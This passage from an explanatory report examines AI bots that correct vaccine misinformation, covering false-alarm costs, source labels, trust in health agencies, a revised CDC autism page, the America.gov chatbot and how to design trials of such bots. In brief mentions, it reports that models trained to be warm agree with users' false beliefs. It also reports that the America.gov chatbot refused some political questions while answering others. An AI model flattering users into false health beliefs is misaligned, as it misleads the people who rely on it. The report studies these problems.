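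Now suppose that a right reply makes one reader's belief 12 points more accurate and a wrong reply makes it 12 points less accurate. This is close to the effects in the conspiracy experiments. The average gain per reply is

(90 × 12 − 45 × 12) / 135 = 4 points

The false alarms cancel two-thirds of the benefit. Researchers who showed people only the 90 correct replies would measure a gain of 12 points and miss this loss.

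The table changes the assumptions. In every row, the bot catches 90% of false posts.

| False posts per 1,000 | True posts wrongly corrected | Wrong replies | Average gain per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 25 of 475 (5%) | 10.7 points |
| 100 | 1% | 9 of 99 (9%) | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 5% | 45 of 135 (33%) | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 5% | 49 of 67 (73%) | −5.6 points |

With these error rates, the bot does more harm than good if fewer than about 5.3% of the posts it checks are false, so whether it is useful depends on where it is used. People who tag a bot under a post probably choose posts that look doubtful, so many of those posts will be false. A bot that scans every post about vaccines will mostly find appointment reminders, news and ordinary complaints about sore arms.

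Anik and colleagues' classifier was wrong about roughly 18% of the test posts it flagged. At that error rate, the same 12-point effect would give an average gain of 7.7 points. But the 18% applies only to a collection with a similar share of false posts, and it would rise if the classifier searched a wider range of posts.

A wrong correction may persuade less than a right one, since people sometimes recognise a false claim about something they know well. If wrong replies moved readers by only 6 points, the average gain in the main example would be 6 points instead of 4. But averaging changes in belief ignores how much harm each mistake could do. Wrongly correcting someone who says that pregnant women should not have the MMR vaccine could do far more harm than wrongly correcting a post about the year a vaccine was introduced.

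Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching more myths. If the bot caught all 100 false posts but still made 45 false alarms, the average gain would rise only from 4.0 to 4.6 points. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the gain to 9.8 points. A bot that posts no correction when the evidence is weak will miss some myths, but it should publish far fewer errors.

A human reviewer could have a similar effect. If the reviewer stopped 80% of the wrong replies and mistakenly stopped 10% of the right ones, the bot would publish 81 right replies and 9 wrong ones, with an average gain of 9.6 points. The 80% figure may be optimistic, because people in Berger and colleagues' data resisted wrong AI advice that often only when they had already reached the right answer themselves. A reviewer who doesn't know the vaccine schedule has no such answer, and the models made more of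 their mistakes on doses and age limits.

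## Can machine-written corrections lower trust in public health?

People trust a chatbot less once they learn it has given them a wrong answer, but no experiment described here has shown that they then trust health agencies less. In one trial, a vaccine chatbot temporarily raised trust in the Hong Kong government. The best evidence of damage is that people who read the CDC's own revised statement on vaccines and autism trusted the CDC less. A chatbot that defers to official sources could repeat that statement to everyone who asks.

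Trust here can mean believing a particular reply, trusting the chatbot enough to ask it again, thinking that the agency it cites is honest and competent, or having confidence in doctors and health services generally. These can change separately. Someone who decides that a chatbot is useless may still follow the family doctor's advice.

Most of the studies measured belief in the message, and some, such as Warren and colleagues' experiment with confidence labels, also measured trust in the chatbot. Very few measured trust in an agency or a government. None measured confidence in public health generally before and after a machine-written correction.

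### One correction under three labels

In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people believe a correction more when it comes from a health authority than from a chatbot. They showed 543 Chinese adults the false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine because it could harm them and the fetus. The participants then saw a correction labelled as coming from the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, China's National Health Commission or an unspecified online source.

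Some people read a one-sided correction, which gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe. Others read a two-sided one, which acknowledged common worries and then answered them. Everyone then rated the statement that pregnant women can safely receive the vaccine, from 1 (totally wrong) to 7 (totally right).

| Label on the correction | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5.09 | 5.56 |
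| Health authority | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| Unspecified source | 5.26 | 5.59 |

People believed the statement more when the correction came from the health authority, by 0.41 points compared with the chatbot (about a third of a standard deviation) and 0.31 points compared with the unspecified source. Belief did not differ detectably between the chatbot and the unspecified source, so the gap between the authority and the chatbot seems to come more from the authority's name raising belief than from the chatbot's name lowering it.

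The experiment covered one claim about one vaccine, and it measured belief with a single question right after participants read a correction. Every participant saw a correction, and the researchers did not ask what people believed beforehand. We can therefore use the results to compare the corrections with each other, but not to tell whether any of them worked better than no correction. The average scores were all well above the midpoint of the scale, perhaps because many participants already thought the vaccine was safe.

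The authority's advantage may not carry over to countries where people trust their health agencies less. In 2026, KFF found that fewer than half of American adults were confident in federal agencies' ability to make recommendations about childhood vaccines.

The labels also named either a chatbot or an agency, whereas a correction bot usually writes the reply itself and cites an agency. Xu and colleagues recommend that chatbots base their corrections on official guidance, but they did not test a label that named both a chatbot and an agency. We don't know how much, if at all, such a reply would benefit from the agency's name.

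### What an AI label does

An experiment on raw milk, separate from the one by Bode and colleagues, came closer to testing that combination. According to Xu and colleagues, the researchers varied whether the source was an expert, whether AI was involved, and whether the accurate information came before or after the false claim. Corrections that came after the claim reduced false beliefs and changed people's intentions for at least a week. Attributing these corrections to AI made little difference.

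The AI label did reduce the benefit when an expert organisation's information was a warning about claims people had not yet seen. Perhaps readers pay more attention to the source when they have no specific claim to check the message against. Most correction bots reply to claims already posted, so the more reassuring result, for corrections that follow a claim, is the relevant one for them.

Xu and colleagues also describe a study of messages discouraging vaping. Telling people which messages came from AI slightly biased them against those messages but did not consistently change how they ranked the messages. In the conspiracy theory experiment covered earlier, a debunking conversation worked whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI.

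The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment published in the *Journal of Science Communication*. The researchers had GPT-4 write posts in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo, on subjects such as food safety and heart health. Some posts were accurate and others imitated common rumours. Each of the 433 participants rated the credibility of eight posts, which appeared either without a label or under a notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

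The AI label made accurate posts seem less credible and false posts more credible. If this holds for replies on social media, labelling everything written by AI could weaken a bot's corrections and strengthen machine-written rumours. The researchers suggest that the label helps confident false claims because people associate computers with objectivity, and hurts accurate explanations because people would prefer to hear them from a human expert.

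That explanation is speculative, and the result shouldn't yet guide labelling policy. The notice referred to text that software had "detected", which may suggest that somebody had tried to hide its origin. A chatbot that openly identifies itself doesn't give that impression. The posts were also standalone claims, so the experiment didn't test a labelled correction beneath a false post.

People are poor at recognising machine-written text, so they usually wouldn't know that an unlabelled reply came from a machine. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 697 people struggled to tell whether a person or GPT-3, a much older model, had written health tweets. An agency might therefore use an unlabelled bot for some time without being noticed. It would probably gain little, since the AI label hardly weakened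 direct corrections in the raw milk experiment, and it would have to justify the concealment if people found out.

### Stating the reader's concern first

Two-sided corrections did better than one-sided ones in the Chinese experiment, by 0.31 points on average. This is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A one-sided correction might read, "The flu shot is safe in pregnancy, and it protects the baby in the first months of life." A two-sided version could add the reason for the worry:

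> Doctors do advise against some vaccines in pregnancy, so it makes sense to ask about this one. Those vaccines contain live viruses, and the flu shot does not. It is safe in pregnancy, and it protects the baby in the first months of life.

The second version mentions the objection and answers it. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from a message that raises an objection without answering it, which may give readers a new reason for doubt. Even answered objections can do harm if the audience had not thought of them. In advertising, where people pay little attention, mentioning a product's weaknesses can make the advertisement less persuasive.

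Xu and colleagues cite a study in which two-sided corrections were especially effective among people with stronger false beliefs, partly because those people appreciated having their view acknowledged. Results for e-cigarettes and HPV vaccination have been more mixed and seem to depend on people's experience and how much the subject matters to them.

Bode and colleagues' affirming replies were no more persuasive to bystanders than neutral ones. But they sympathised with the reader's confusion without addressing any particular objection. If the benefit comes from answering the objection, an empathetic opening alone won't provide it. The model also has to identify the right objection, and Lisker and colleagues found that models often attributed fear to people who had expressed none.

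In the Chinese experiment, a two-sided format seemed to help in general, but it's unclear whether it helped the chatbot more than the health authority. It added 0.47 points for the chatbot and 0.15 for the health authority. With about 90 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The format might still be especially useful to a chatbot, which can't rely on an agency's reputation.

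Xu and colleagues argue that the label affects how credible the source seems, while the format affects how persuasive the argument seems. However, participants' ratings of the source and the argument were highly correlated (0.85), so they may have based both on one overall impression of the correction.

### Trust in a government and in the WHO

The Hong Kong trial mentioned earlier directly measured trust in a government. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, studied 177 adults who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine or had taken one only because a government, school or employer required it. For five weeks, one group took online lessons and discussed them with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing. The other group received weekly messages linking to government websites on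 similar subjects.

The researchers asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the Hong Kong government to provide the best possible information about COVID-19 vaccines.

| When measured | Chatbot group | Website group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40.7 | 42.0 | |
| After five weeks | 55.6 | 44.1 | 11.5 (0.03 to 23.0) |
| Three months later | 47.2 | 44.8 | 2.4 (−6.8 to 11.6) |
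| Six months later | 48.6 | 44.3 | 4.3 (−6.4 to 15.0) |

Trust rose by about 15 points in the chatbot group, but the interval for the difference between the groups barely excludes zero. Most of the difference had disappeared by the later surveys. Before the analysis, the researchers also removed many extreme values, which they describe as the "30% top outliers". Removing that much data can change a borderline result, although they say a second analysis, of people with complete data, supported their findings.

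The chatbot may not have caused the rise. One of the five lessons covered the government's efforts during the pandemic, and Li and colleagues suggest that this lesson contributed. The website group also received links about those efforts but may have skimmed them, whereas the chatbot group had to score over 80% on a quiz before moving on. One participant said that data on safety and side effects had eased their suspicion that the government had promoted the vaccines too quickly.

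The trial is still useful evidence that official-sounding chatbots don't always annoy sceptical people. The participants started with fairly low trust, and on average they didn't become more suspicious. But the chatbot followed a planned structure and couldn't answer questions outside its scope, so it had fewer chances to invent facts than a general chatbot. The trial can't show how a serious mistake would have affected trust.

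Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026), in *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, analysed survey answers from 416 Americans who had used chatbots before. In early 2023, the researchers asked them to spend at least five minutes with Florence, a chatbot that the WHO presents as a "digital health worker", on three questions about COVID-19 vaccines. The participants then rated both Florence and the WHO.

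People who found Florence more competent or more caring also tended to think that the WHO listened to the public and tried to understand it (standardised coefficients of 0.46 for competence and 0.38 for caring, where 0 means no relationship). People who rated the WHO higher on this were more willing to get a vaccine or booster (0.55). Worries about Florence's privacy and security had, on average, no clear relationship with opinions of the WHO.

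This pattern could arise because a good chatbot improves its owner's reputation and a bad one damages it, or because people who already liked the WHO rated its chatbot generously. The survey did not measure trust in the WHO before the conversation, so Lan and colleagues rightly describe their results as associations. It also measured whether people thought the WHO listens, which is different from whether they thought it tells the truth.

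The survey continued only with people who passed three early checks, including one that asked which agency was responsible for the chatbot, so everyone in the analysis knew it was the WHO's. Many people who read a reply online won't notice which agency it cites, so they have less reason to credit or blame that agency for what they read.

### Doubt that spreads to true claims

Even accurate corrections could weaken trust, because repeated warnings that information is false could make people suspicious of everything, including accurate health advice. In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues reported experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but they also made true claims seem less credible.

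How much this matters depends on what people usually read. Suppose a correction lowers belief in false claims by 10 points and belief in true ones by 4. Discernment improves by 6 points, which looks like a success. But if nine in ten of the claims a person meets are true, their beliefs become less accurate by an average of 2.6 points per claim:

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a study should report belief in true claims separately from belief in false ones. A parent who becomes more suspicious of both rumours and the vaccine schedule has not clearly benefited.

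The experiments did not test machine-written corrections. Fact-checking also does not always make people more sceptical, since professional fact-checks raised belief in true headlines in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. A bot can have that effect if people ask it about all sorts of claims, but not if it only replies to false posts.

### Frequent chatbot users and vaccine myths

KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 American adults in May and asked about four false claims. Among the 20% who used AI for health information or advice at least weekly, 35% thought it definitely or probably true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of people who never used AI for this. This difference alone does not show that chatbots are spreading vaccine myths.

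Frequent users were also more likely to believe the myth that mRNA vaccines alter DNA. The relationship remained after KFF accounted for age, race and ethnicity, education and political party. With roughly 500 weekly users in the poll, the gap on autism is too large to be due to sampling error.

Many people counted as believing a myth only leaned towards it. Fewer than one in ten adults were sure that any of the myths was true, and for each myth at least half answered "probably true" or "probably false".

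The poll can't show whether chatbots made anyone believe a myth, because each person answered only once. People who already doubt vaccines may be more likely to consult a chatbot, perhaps because they don't believe their doctor. Even a small difference in chatbot use would make the myth more common among users, without any chatbot having changed anyone's mind. Suppose that 25% of adults believed the myth before chatbots existed, and that 28% of these believers now use AI weekly, compared with 17% of everyone else. About 20% of adults would then be weekly users, and about 35% of them would believe the myth, compared with 22% of other people.

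Not having a trusted or regular doctor could also make people more likely both to believe health misinformation and to use chatbots, even if neither causes the other. KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026) reports that 39% of people without a doctor or other provider they trusted believed the autism myth or leaned towards it, compared with 24% of those who had one. In a March KFF poll, 18% of people who used AI for health information said that not having a regular provider was a major reason, and 19% said the same about the cost of seeing one.

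Social media is another possible explanation. People who used it weekly for health information were even more likely to believe the autism myth (37%, compared with 16% of those who never did). Many of them may also consult chatbots, and they may have learned the myth from a video before asking a chatbot about it.

The experiments covered earlier make it unlikely that chatbots are the main cause of lower trust in public health. Models answered most questions about vaccine myths correctly, and debunking conversations lowered belief in false claims. But in most of those experiments, researchers told the model to debunk. Ordinary users can ask leading questions, and models trained to be warm agree with false beliefs more often. A chatbot could therefore mislead some people while helping others. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly encourage some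 of them to use a chatbot.

### When the official source changes

Developers often tell health chatbots to rely on official sources. This is usually good advice, because an official table can prevent mistakes about doses and age limits. It works less well when an agency changes its position without good evidence. The CDC's page on autism and vaccines used to say that studies had found "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to Good Morning America.

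The November 2025 version of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism*" but disputes that claim. According to a note, the heading remains because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

That version's argument relies heavily on a distinction between vaccines. For several vaccines given to infants, the CDC quotes older reviews that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link with autism. For MMR, it acknowledges that reviews found no association "with a high strength of evidence", then criticises the studies those reviews relied on. The summary at the top omits these details, so a parent who reads only the summary would miss them.

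The CDC had changed the statement again by 24 July 2026. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the updated website still described "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. The scientific evidence had not shifted to support that description. In August, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had not yet produced evidence of a link. President Trump had nevertheless blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to them.

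Other official bodies disagree with the CDC. The WHO concludes that the most rigorous studies do not support a causal link between vaccines and autism. Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation told KRDO that European countries, Britain, Canada and Mexico have stood by the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. She said her organisation had for years sent families to the CDC's website for information.

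The old heading and new summary on the CDC's page disagree, which can make a correction bot contradict itself. Retrieval systems commonly search short passages instead of whole pages, so one search might return the heading and another the summary. The bot could then give two parents opposite answers on the same day and cite the same page for both.

A bot can also give a correct answer but cite a source that no longer supports it. A model trained on the CDC's older wording may correctly say that vaccines do not cause autism and link to the CDC without checking its current page. A suspicious parent who follows the link will find that the agency now disputes that statement. To that parent, the page will look like proof that the bot was dishonest, even though its answer was correct.

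Vaccine schedules pose a similar problem. KFF reported that in 2026 a federal judge put recent changes to the American childhood schedule on hold and suspended the appointments of 13 members of the committee that recommends vaccines. A bot using a copy of the schedule saved a week earlier would have presented suspended recommendations as current.

An instruction to use official sources therefore has to specify which sources count and what to do when they conflict. Deferring to a single agency keeps the model from selecting facts arbitrarily and lets people hold the agency responsible for the advice. But the model will then repeat any mistake the agency makes to anyone who asks.

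A fixed set of expert-checked documents, like the database behind the Chinese HPV chatbot, protects a bot from sudden political changes to health advice, but it also delays legitimate changes, such as a new warning about a side effect. Someone has to decide which changes to accept, and the reasonable test is whether new evidence supports them.

Drawing on several agencies and medical societies seems safer for questions as well studied as this one. The bot could say that vaccines do not cause autism, that the WHO and other countries' health agencies agree, and that the CDC has changed its wording without new evidence of a link. Disclosing this conflict has a drawback, because people react worse to disagreement among experts than to other kinds of uncertainty. But if the bot leaves it out, readers may discover it on their own. None of the studies described here compared these options.

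People can distrust one CDC page without distrusting the whole agency. One researcher told The Transmitter that most of the CDC's other information on autism was accurate and helpful. A well-designed bot could keep relying on the CDC where its advice still matches the evidence, though few parents know enough to do this themselves.

### America.gov

The US government's chatbot shows that relying on official sources can be difficult. Gounder points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. On the day the White House launched America.gov, Kennedy said AI could offer people a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He also suggested that AI might contradict people who say a vaccine prevents transmission.

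Gounder asked 37 questions and got both right and wrong answers, so the promise to use only official sources does not guarantee accuracy. It can't do so while an official page on autism disputes a statement that the evidence supports.

The US government's chatbot also answered political questions inconsistently. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it at first contradicted some of the president's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering certain political questions but continued to debunk other claims. The refusals led to speculation that the administration had interfered. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers about the election while others got refusals.

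These were not health questions, but people may use them to judge the chatbot's independence. Someone who sees it refuse to say who won an election has reason to wonder whether politics also affects its answers on vaccines. Supporters of the president might instead have trusted it less when it contradicted him. No study described here has measured either reaction.

The changes also limit what a test like Gounder's can show. If the operator can alter a chatbot within a day or two, and users get different answers to the same question, 37 answers show only how it behaved for one person at one time.

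### From a visible error to distrust of an agency

A bot's mistake can damage public health only if several things happen in sequence. There is strong evidence for the early steps but little for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The bot gives a wrong answer | Measured. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models made more mistakes about dosing than about myths |
| The reader finds out | Measured. Without feedback, people in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed an adviser that was always wrong |
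| The reader trusts the bot less | Tested. Trust fell sharply in Warren and colleagues' experiment once people learned that an answer was wrong |
| The reader blames the agency it cites | Not tested. Lan and colleagues found only that opinions of a chatbot and its agency go together |
| The reader trusts doctors and health services less | Not tested for chatbot errors |

Readers probably don't notice most mistakes. Suppose an agency's bot sends 100,000 replies, each to a different reader, and 5% contain an error. If one in five readers who receive an error notices it, and half of those blame the agency, 500 people will think less of the agency. The 4,000 who don't notice may be worse off, because they have the wrong information and no reason to check it.

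The fourth step is the hardest to predict. A reader might blame the agency for putting its name to an unreliable machine, or might blame only the machine. People who expect mistakes from a chatbot may not hold them against the CDC. According to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), only about a third of adults who had recently used AI for health information trusted its accuracy.

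Branding probably matters a lot. An agency's name may add credibility to a chatbot, as the health authority's label did in the Chinese experiment, but the agency then has more to lose if the chatbot makes a mistake. An independent bot that only cites the agency exposes it to less blame, unless the error is on the agency's own page.

There is better evidence that an agency's own statements can lower trust in it. In Böhm and colleagues' experiment, the CDC's new wording on autism reduced trust in the CDC. In the British vaccine experiment, people lost trust in a government representative whose confident announcement proved wrong. Participants in both experiments knew the message came from an official source. A bot's error might have a similar effect if people think the bot speaks for the agency, but no experiment described here has tested that.

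An accurate correction can also lower trust. A parent who is certain that a vaccine harmed their child may see that the correction cites a health agency and conclude that the agency is lying. Some participants in the debunking conversations complained that the chatbot accepted whatever officials said. A study that measured only the effects of errors would miss this loss of trust.

An error can damage an agency's reputation much faster when news outlets report it. Gounder and Lotz both published their tests of America.gov the day after its launch. Readers of such an article don't have to spot the mistake, because a journalist has already found it and named the institution responsible. A single bad answer in a widely shared screenshot could therefore damage an agency more than thousands of unnoticed errors.

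## How can a correction system be tested for these harms?

Automatic scores can show whether a correction is polite, on topic and consistent with its sources. Only a trial with readers can show whether it makes them less willing to vaccinate or less trusting, and the trial has to be large. Detecting a 3-point fall in intention to vaccinate requires about 1,090 people per group, and detecting the same fall among the most hostile tenth of readers requires recruiting ten times as many. The operator also has to keep checking after release, because both the model and the official advice can change.

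### What the automatic scores measure

Developers usually begin with automatic scores because a program can rate thousands of replies for little money. Anik and colleagues and Song and colleagues both report politeness scores from a classifier that Srinivasan and Choi (2022) describe in *TyDiP*. Its designers trained it on 1,926 requests in English, then tested it on requests between Wikipedia editors in nine other languages. A typical request ends, "Could you please explain your rationale for the change?" The classifier was right about 89% of the time in English and 81% on average in the other languages.

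In English requests, thanks and verbs such as "could" tend to go with higher politeness ratings. But a correction is a different kind of message. If it opens with a stock phrase like "Thank you for sharing", it may score well for politeness even if a worried parent finds it condescending.

Anik and colleagues measure relevance with BM25, a search-engine formula that scores a reply on the words it shares with the post and gives rare words more weight. Word order and meaning don't affect the score. "Vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" are almost identical by this measure, so a reply that endorsed the myth could score as well as one that refuted it.

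Other measures compare each reply with a reference answer. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) compared four such measures with the average ratings of 26 people. None was significantly related to how relevant, factual, cogent or correct people found the replies.

Automatic scores can even rank the worse system higher. Cima and colleagues ranked seven ways of generating replies to toxic comments, once by automatic scores and once by human ratings. When the raters could see the conversation, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.43, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse). For one of the methods that scored best automatically, 91% of the replies did not ask the other person to behave better, and 9% were toxic. Seven methods are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but this example is still a reason to read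 the replies.

The language model that rated factual accuracy for Anik and colleagues agreed well with people (a kappa of at least 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Models agree with people much less on some other qualities. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models rate replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. The models' agreement with experts on single replies never rose above 0.19.

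The models agreed with one another far more than with the experts. When comparing pairs of replies for coherence, two models reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other but no more than 0.21 with the experts. Approval from a second model is therefore weak evidence that a reply is good. Newer models may judge better, but developers would need to check their judgments against human ratings for each quality they care about.

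Even a perfect accuracy rating would show only that a reply matches the documents the system retrieved. If those documents were outdated or left out an important warning, a reply with the same flaw would still pass.

An accurate reply can also do harm. The CDC text on flu vaccine myths that Nyhan and Reifler tested would probably have scored well on every measure described here, yet worried readers became less willing to get the vaccine. Scoring only the text misses harm that depends on who reads it.

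### Checking the claims one at a time

A single accuracy score can hide a dangerous mistake among several true statements. Reviewers should split each reply into separate claims and compare each one with a source, noting the source's date and country. Suppose a bot writes:

> The HPV vaccine prevents most cervical cancers. Teenagers need two doses. It has no side effects.

The first claim is right. The second was right in Britain until September 2023, when it moved to one dose for most teenagers, so a reviewer relying on an old leaflet would approve it. The third is false because sore arms and headaches are common and a severe allergic reaction is possible, though very rare. Reviewers also have to check for omissions, such as a missing warning for someone who reacted badly to an earlier dose.

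A correction system can make dangerous errors even if a sample of its replies contains none. If reviewers check 300 replies and find no such error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number checked. At that rate, a bot that sends 100,000 replies would send about 1,000 dangerous ones.

The test should include true posts, in about the proportion the bot will process in use, because wrongly flagging true posts can cancel much of its benefit. It should also include questions that nobody can answer yet. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* put 20 questions to five models and received 100 answers and no refusals. Answering was reasonable because the questions came from clinical guidelines, but a test with only such questions can't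 show whether a model declines to answer when it should.

### Changing the tone and keeping the facts

To separate the effects of tone and certainty, researchers can write four versions of one reply:

| | Certainty that fits the evidence | Overstated certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | "The flu shot can't give you the flu. In a good year it cuts the risk of flu by roughly 40% to 60%." | "The flu shot can't give you the flu. It will cut your risk of flu by 60% this winter." |
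| **Hostile** | "Try reading something before you post. The flu shot can't give you the flu. In a good year it cuts the risk of flu by roughly 40% to 60%." | "Try reading something before you post. The flu shot can't give you the flu. It will cut your risk of flu by 60% this winter." |

Each participant reads one version but counts towards both comparisons, which makes the design efficient. With 545 people per version, 1,090 read a hostile reply and 1,090 a neutral one, and the split between overstated and well-judged claims is the same. Testing whether hostility and overstatement are worse in combination would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

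*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) varied an AI system's certainty separately from its correctness. In the study, 208 people each saw eight claims with AI verdicts that could be right or wrong, and certain or uncertain. For each claim, they decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open the underlying documents in the same window, and they rated these as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong.

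That finding may not carry over to ordinary replies, which usually give only links. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. A trial should therefore present sources exactly as the finished bot will.

Before the trial, a small group should rate the versions to confirm that they differ in tone. In Bode and colleagues' raw milk experiment, people did not find the affirming replies more civil than the neutral ones. Researchers should also test overconfidence later, because much of its harm appears when the evidence changes. In the flu example, they could show everyone the vaccine's actual results at the end of winter and measure whose trust falls most.

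### The groups to compare

The main trial should show all participants the same false post, then randomly assign them to see the model's reply, a health agency's existing page, or no reply. Comparing the model's reply with no reply tests whether the correction backfires, and comparing it with the agency's page, as the HPV trial did, shows whether it improves on that page.

A trial on a real social network has to randomise whole threads, because everyone in a thread can see the reply. Hou and colleagues similarly randomised school classes instead of individual parents. People in the same thread tend to resemble each other, so each additional reader adds less information. The number of people needed grows by a factor of

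1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of readers per thread and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 20 readers per thread and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which nearly doubles the size of the trial.

### What to ask, and when

Participants should answer the main questions before they see any correction, preferably on another day. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) surveyed parents about a week beforehand to make them less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

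A correction can also appear to backfire because participants guess the study's aim, according to a 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues that *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* summarises. Relying on a single question can have the same effect, so Ecker and colleagues measured each outcome with several questions.

A trial should also include both questions with written answers and rating scales, because the two can give different results. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes an experiment in which people had reason to distrust the source of a correction. One participant reasoned that if "they" said a sports arena had not caused a government deficit, it probably had. After the correction, participants' written answers relied more on the misinformation, but their answers on rating scales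 showed no such effect.

The trial should measure people's intention to vaccinate and their belief in the myth and in some true health claims. It should separately measure their trust in the bot, in the agency it cites and in doctors. Vaccination records are a better measure of behaviour than people's own reports.

In the HPV trial, researchers asked parents beforehand how much they trusted public health institutions, but did not include trust among the outcomes. Asking again afterwards would have taken little effort. The researchers did check for effects beyond the HPV vaccine, and found no change in general vaccine hesitancy or in intention to vaccinate the child against flu or COVID-19.

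Participants should answer the same questions immediately afterwards and again several weeks later, although many will have dropped out by then. Of the 1,297 parents in the HPV trial, 893 answered the question about their intention at 45 days. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* recruited 1,500 people for surveys before and after the 2024 Olympics, but its backfire analysis included only the 606 who completed both surveys and passed an attention check.

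Dropping out of a study can be a sign of harm. In the HPV trial, 39 parents in one chatbot group and 33 in the other opened the second survey but left before giving their intention, compared with 11 assigned to see no message and 9 assigned to read the government material. Some may have found the chat too long. But if the most annoyed people leave, the average result among those who stay will look better than it should. Researchers can ask people who quit for one final answer, and should report how many left each group.

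### Planning for the most hostile readers

Researchers should decide which participants count as hostile before they see any results. For example, they could choose the 10% who gave the most negative answers about vaccines in the first survey. They should publish that definition with the rest of their plan, so that nobody can try several definitions and report the most striking result.

Publishing a plan also lets readers see later changes, including good ones. Sehgal and colleagues had planned to exclude parents who failed attention checks, but they kept everyone and explained the change. This preserved the balance created by random assignment. They also looked for differences between types of parents and found no significant ones, but they labelled that analysis exploratory.

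### How many people a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation and d the smallest difference worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. Power is the chance that the trial will find a statistically significant result if the true difference is d. To detect a 3-point fall on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25,

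n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090

A standard deviation of 25 is realistic, since it matches the spread of changes in parents' intention in the HPV trial. The parents' first answers varied more, with a standard deviation of 34, so a trial that measured intention only once would need about 2,040 people per group.

A trial with three groups would need 3,270 people. It would have to enroll about 4,750 to still have that many after 45 days, if people dropped out at a rate similar to the HPV trial's.

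If the concern is the most hostile tenth of the sample, each group must contain about 10,900 people to include 1,090 hostile ones, or 32,700 people across three groups. Giving 32,700 people a short screening survey and inviting only the 3,270 most hostile to the trial would be cheaper, but that trial could not show whether hostile readers react differently from everyone else. To detect a 3-point difference between the effects on hostile readers and on other readers, a trial would need about 12,100 people per group.

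Detecting an effect on behaviour can require more participants than detecting an effect on intention. If 10% of people who see no reply get vaccinated during the trial, detecting a fall to 8% among those who see one requires about 3,200 people per group. Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, lists a planned HPV vaccine trial with a target of 18,000 participants. It will test a chatbot among other methods and measure awareness, intention and vaccination.

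### What "no backfire" can mean

The smaller a trial is, the larger the fall it could miss. The figures in the table are for a trial that finds exactly no difference between two groups, with a standard deviation of 25.

| People per group | 95% confidence interval, in points | Smallest fall it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −13 to +13 | 18 points |
| 100 | −7 to +7 | 10 points |
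| 324 | −4 to +4 | 5.5 points |
| 1,090 | −2 to +2 | 3 points |
| 10,900 | −0.7 to +0.7 | 1 point |

Each chatbot group in the HPV trial had 324 parents, so the most hostile tenth of a group is only about 32 people. Finding no difference among them would not rule out a fall of 12 points.

A better approach is to state in advance the largest acceptable fall, and to report "no meaningful backfire" only if the confidence interval excludes a fall that large. If the limit is 3 points and each group has 1,090 people, a correction that has no effect will pass this test about 80% of the time. In a smaller trial, a harmless correction would often fail, which is appropriate because the trial would provide too little evidence to rule out an unacceptable fall.

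### After release

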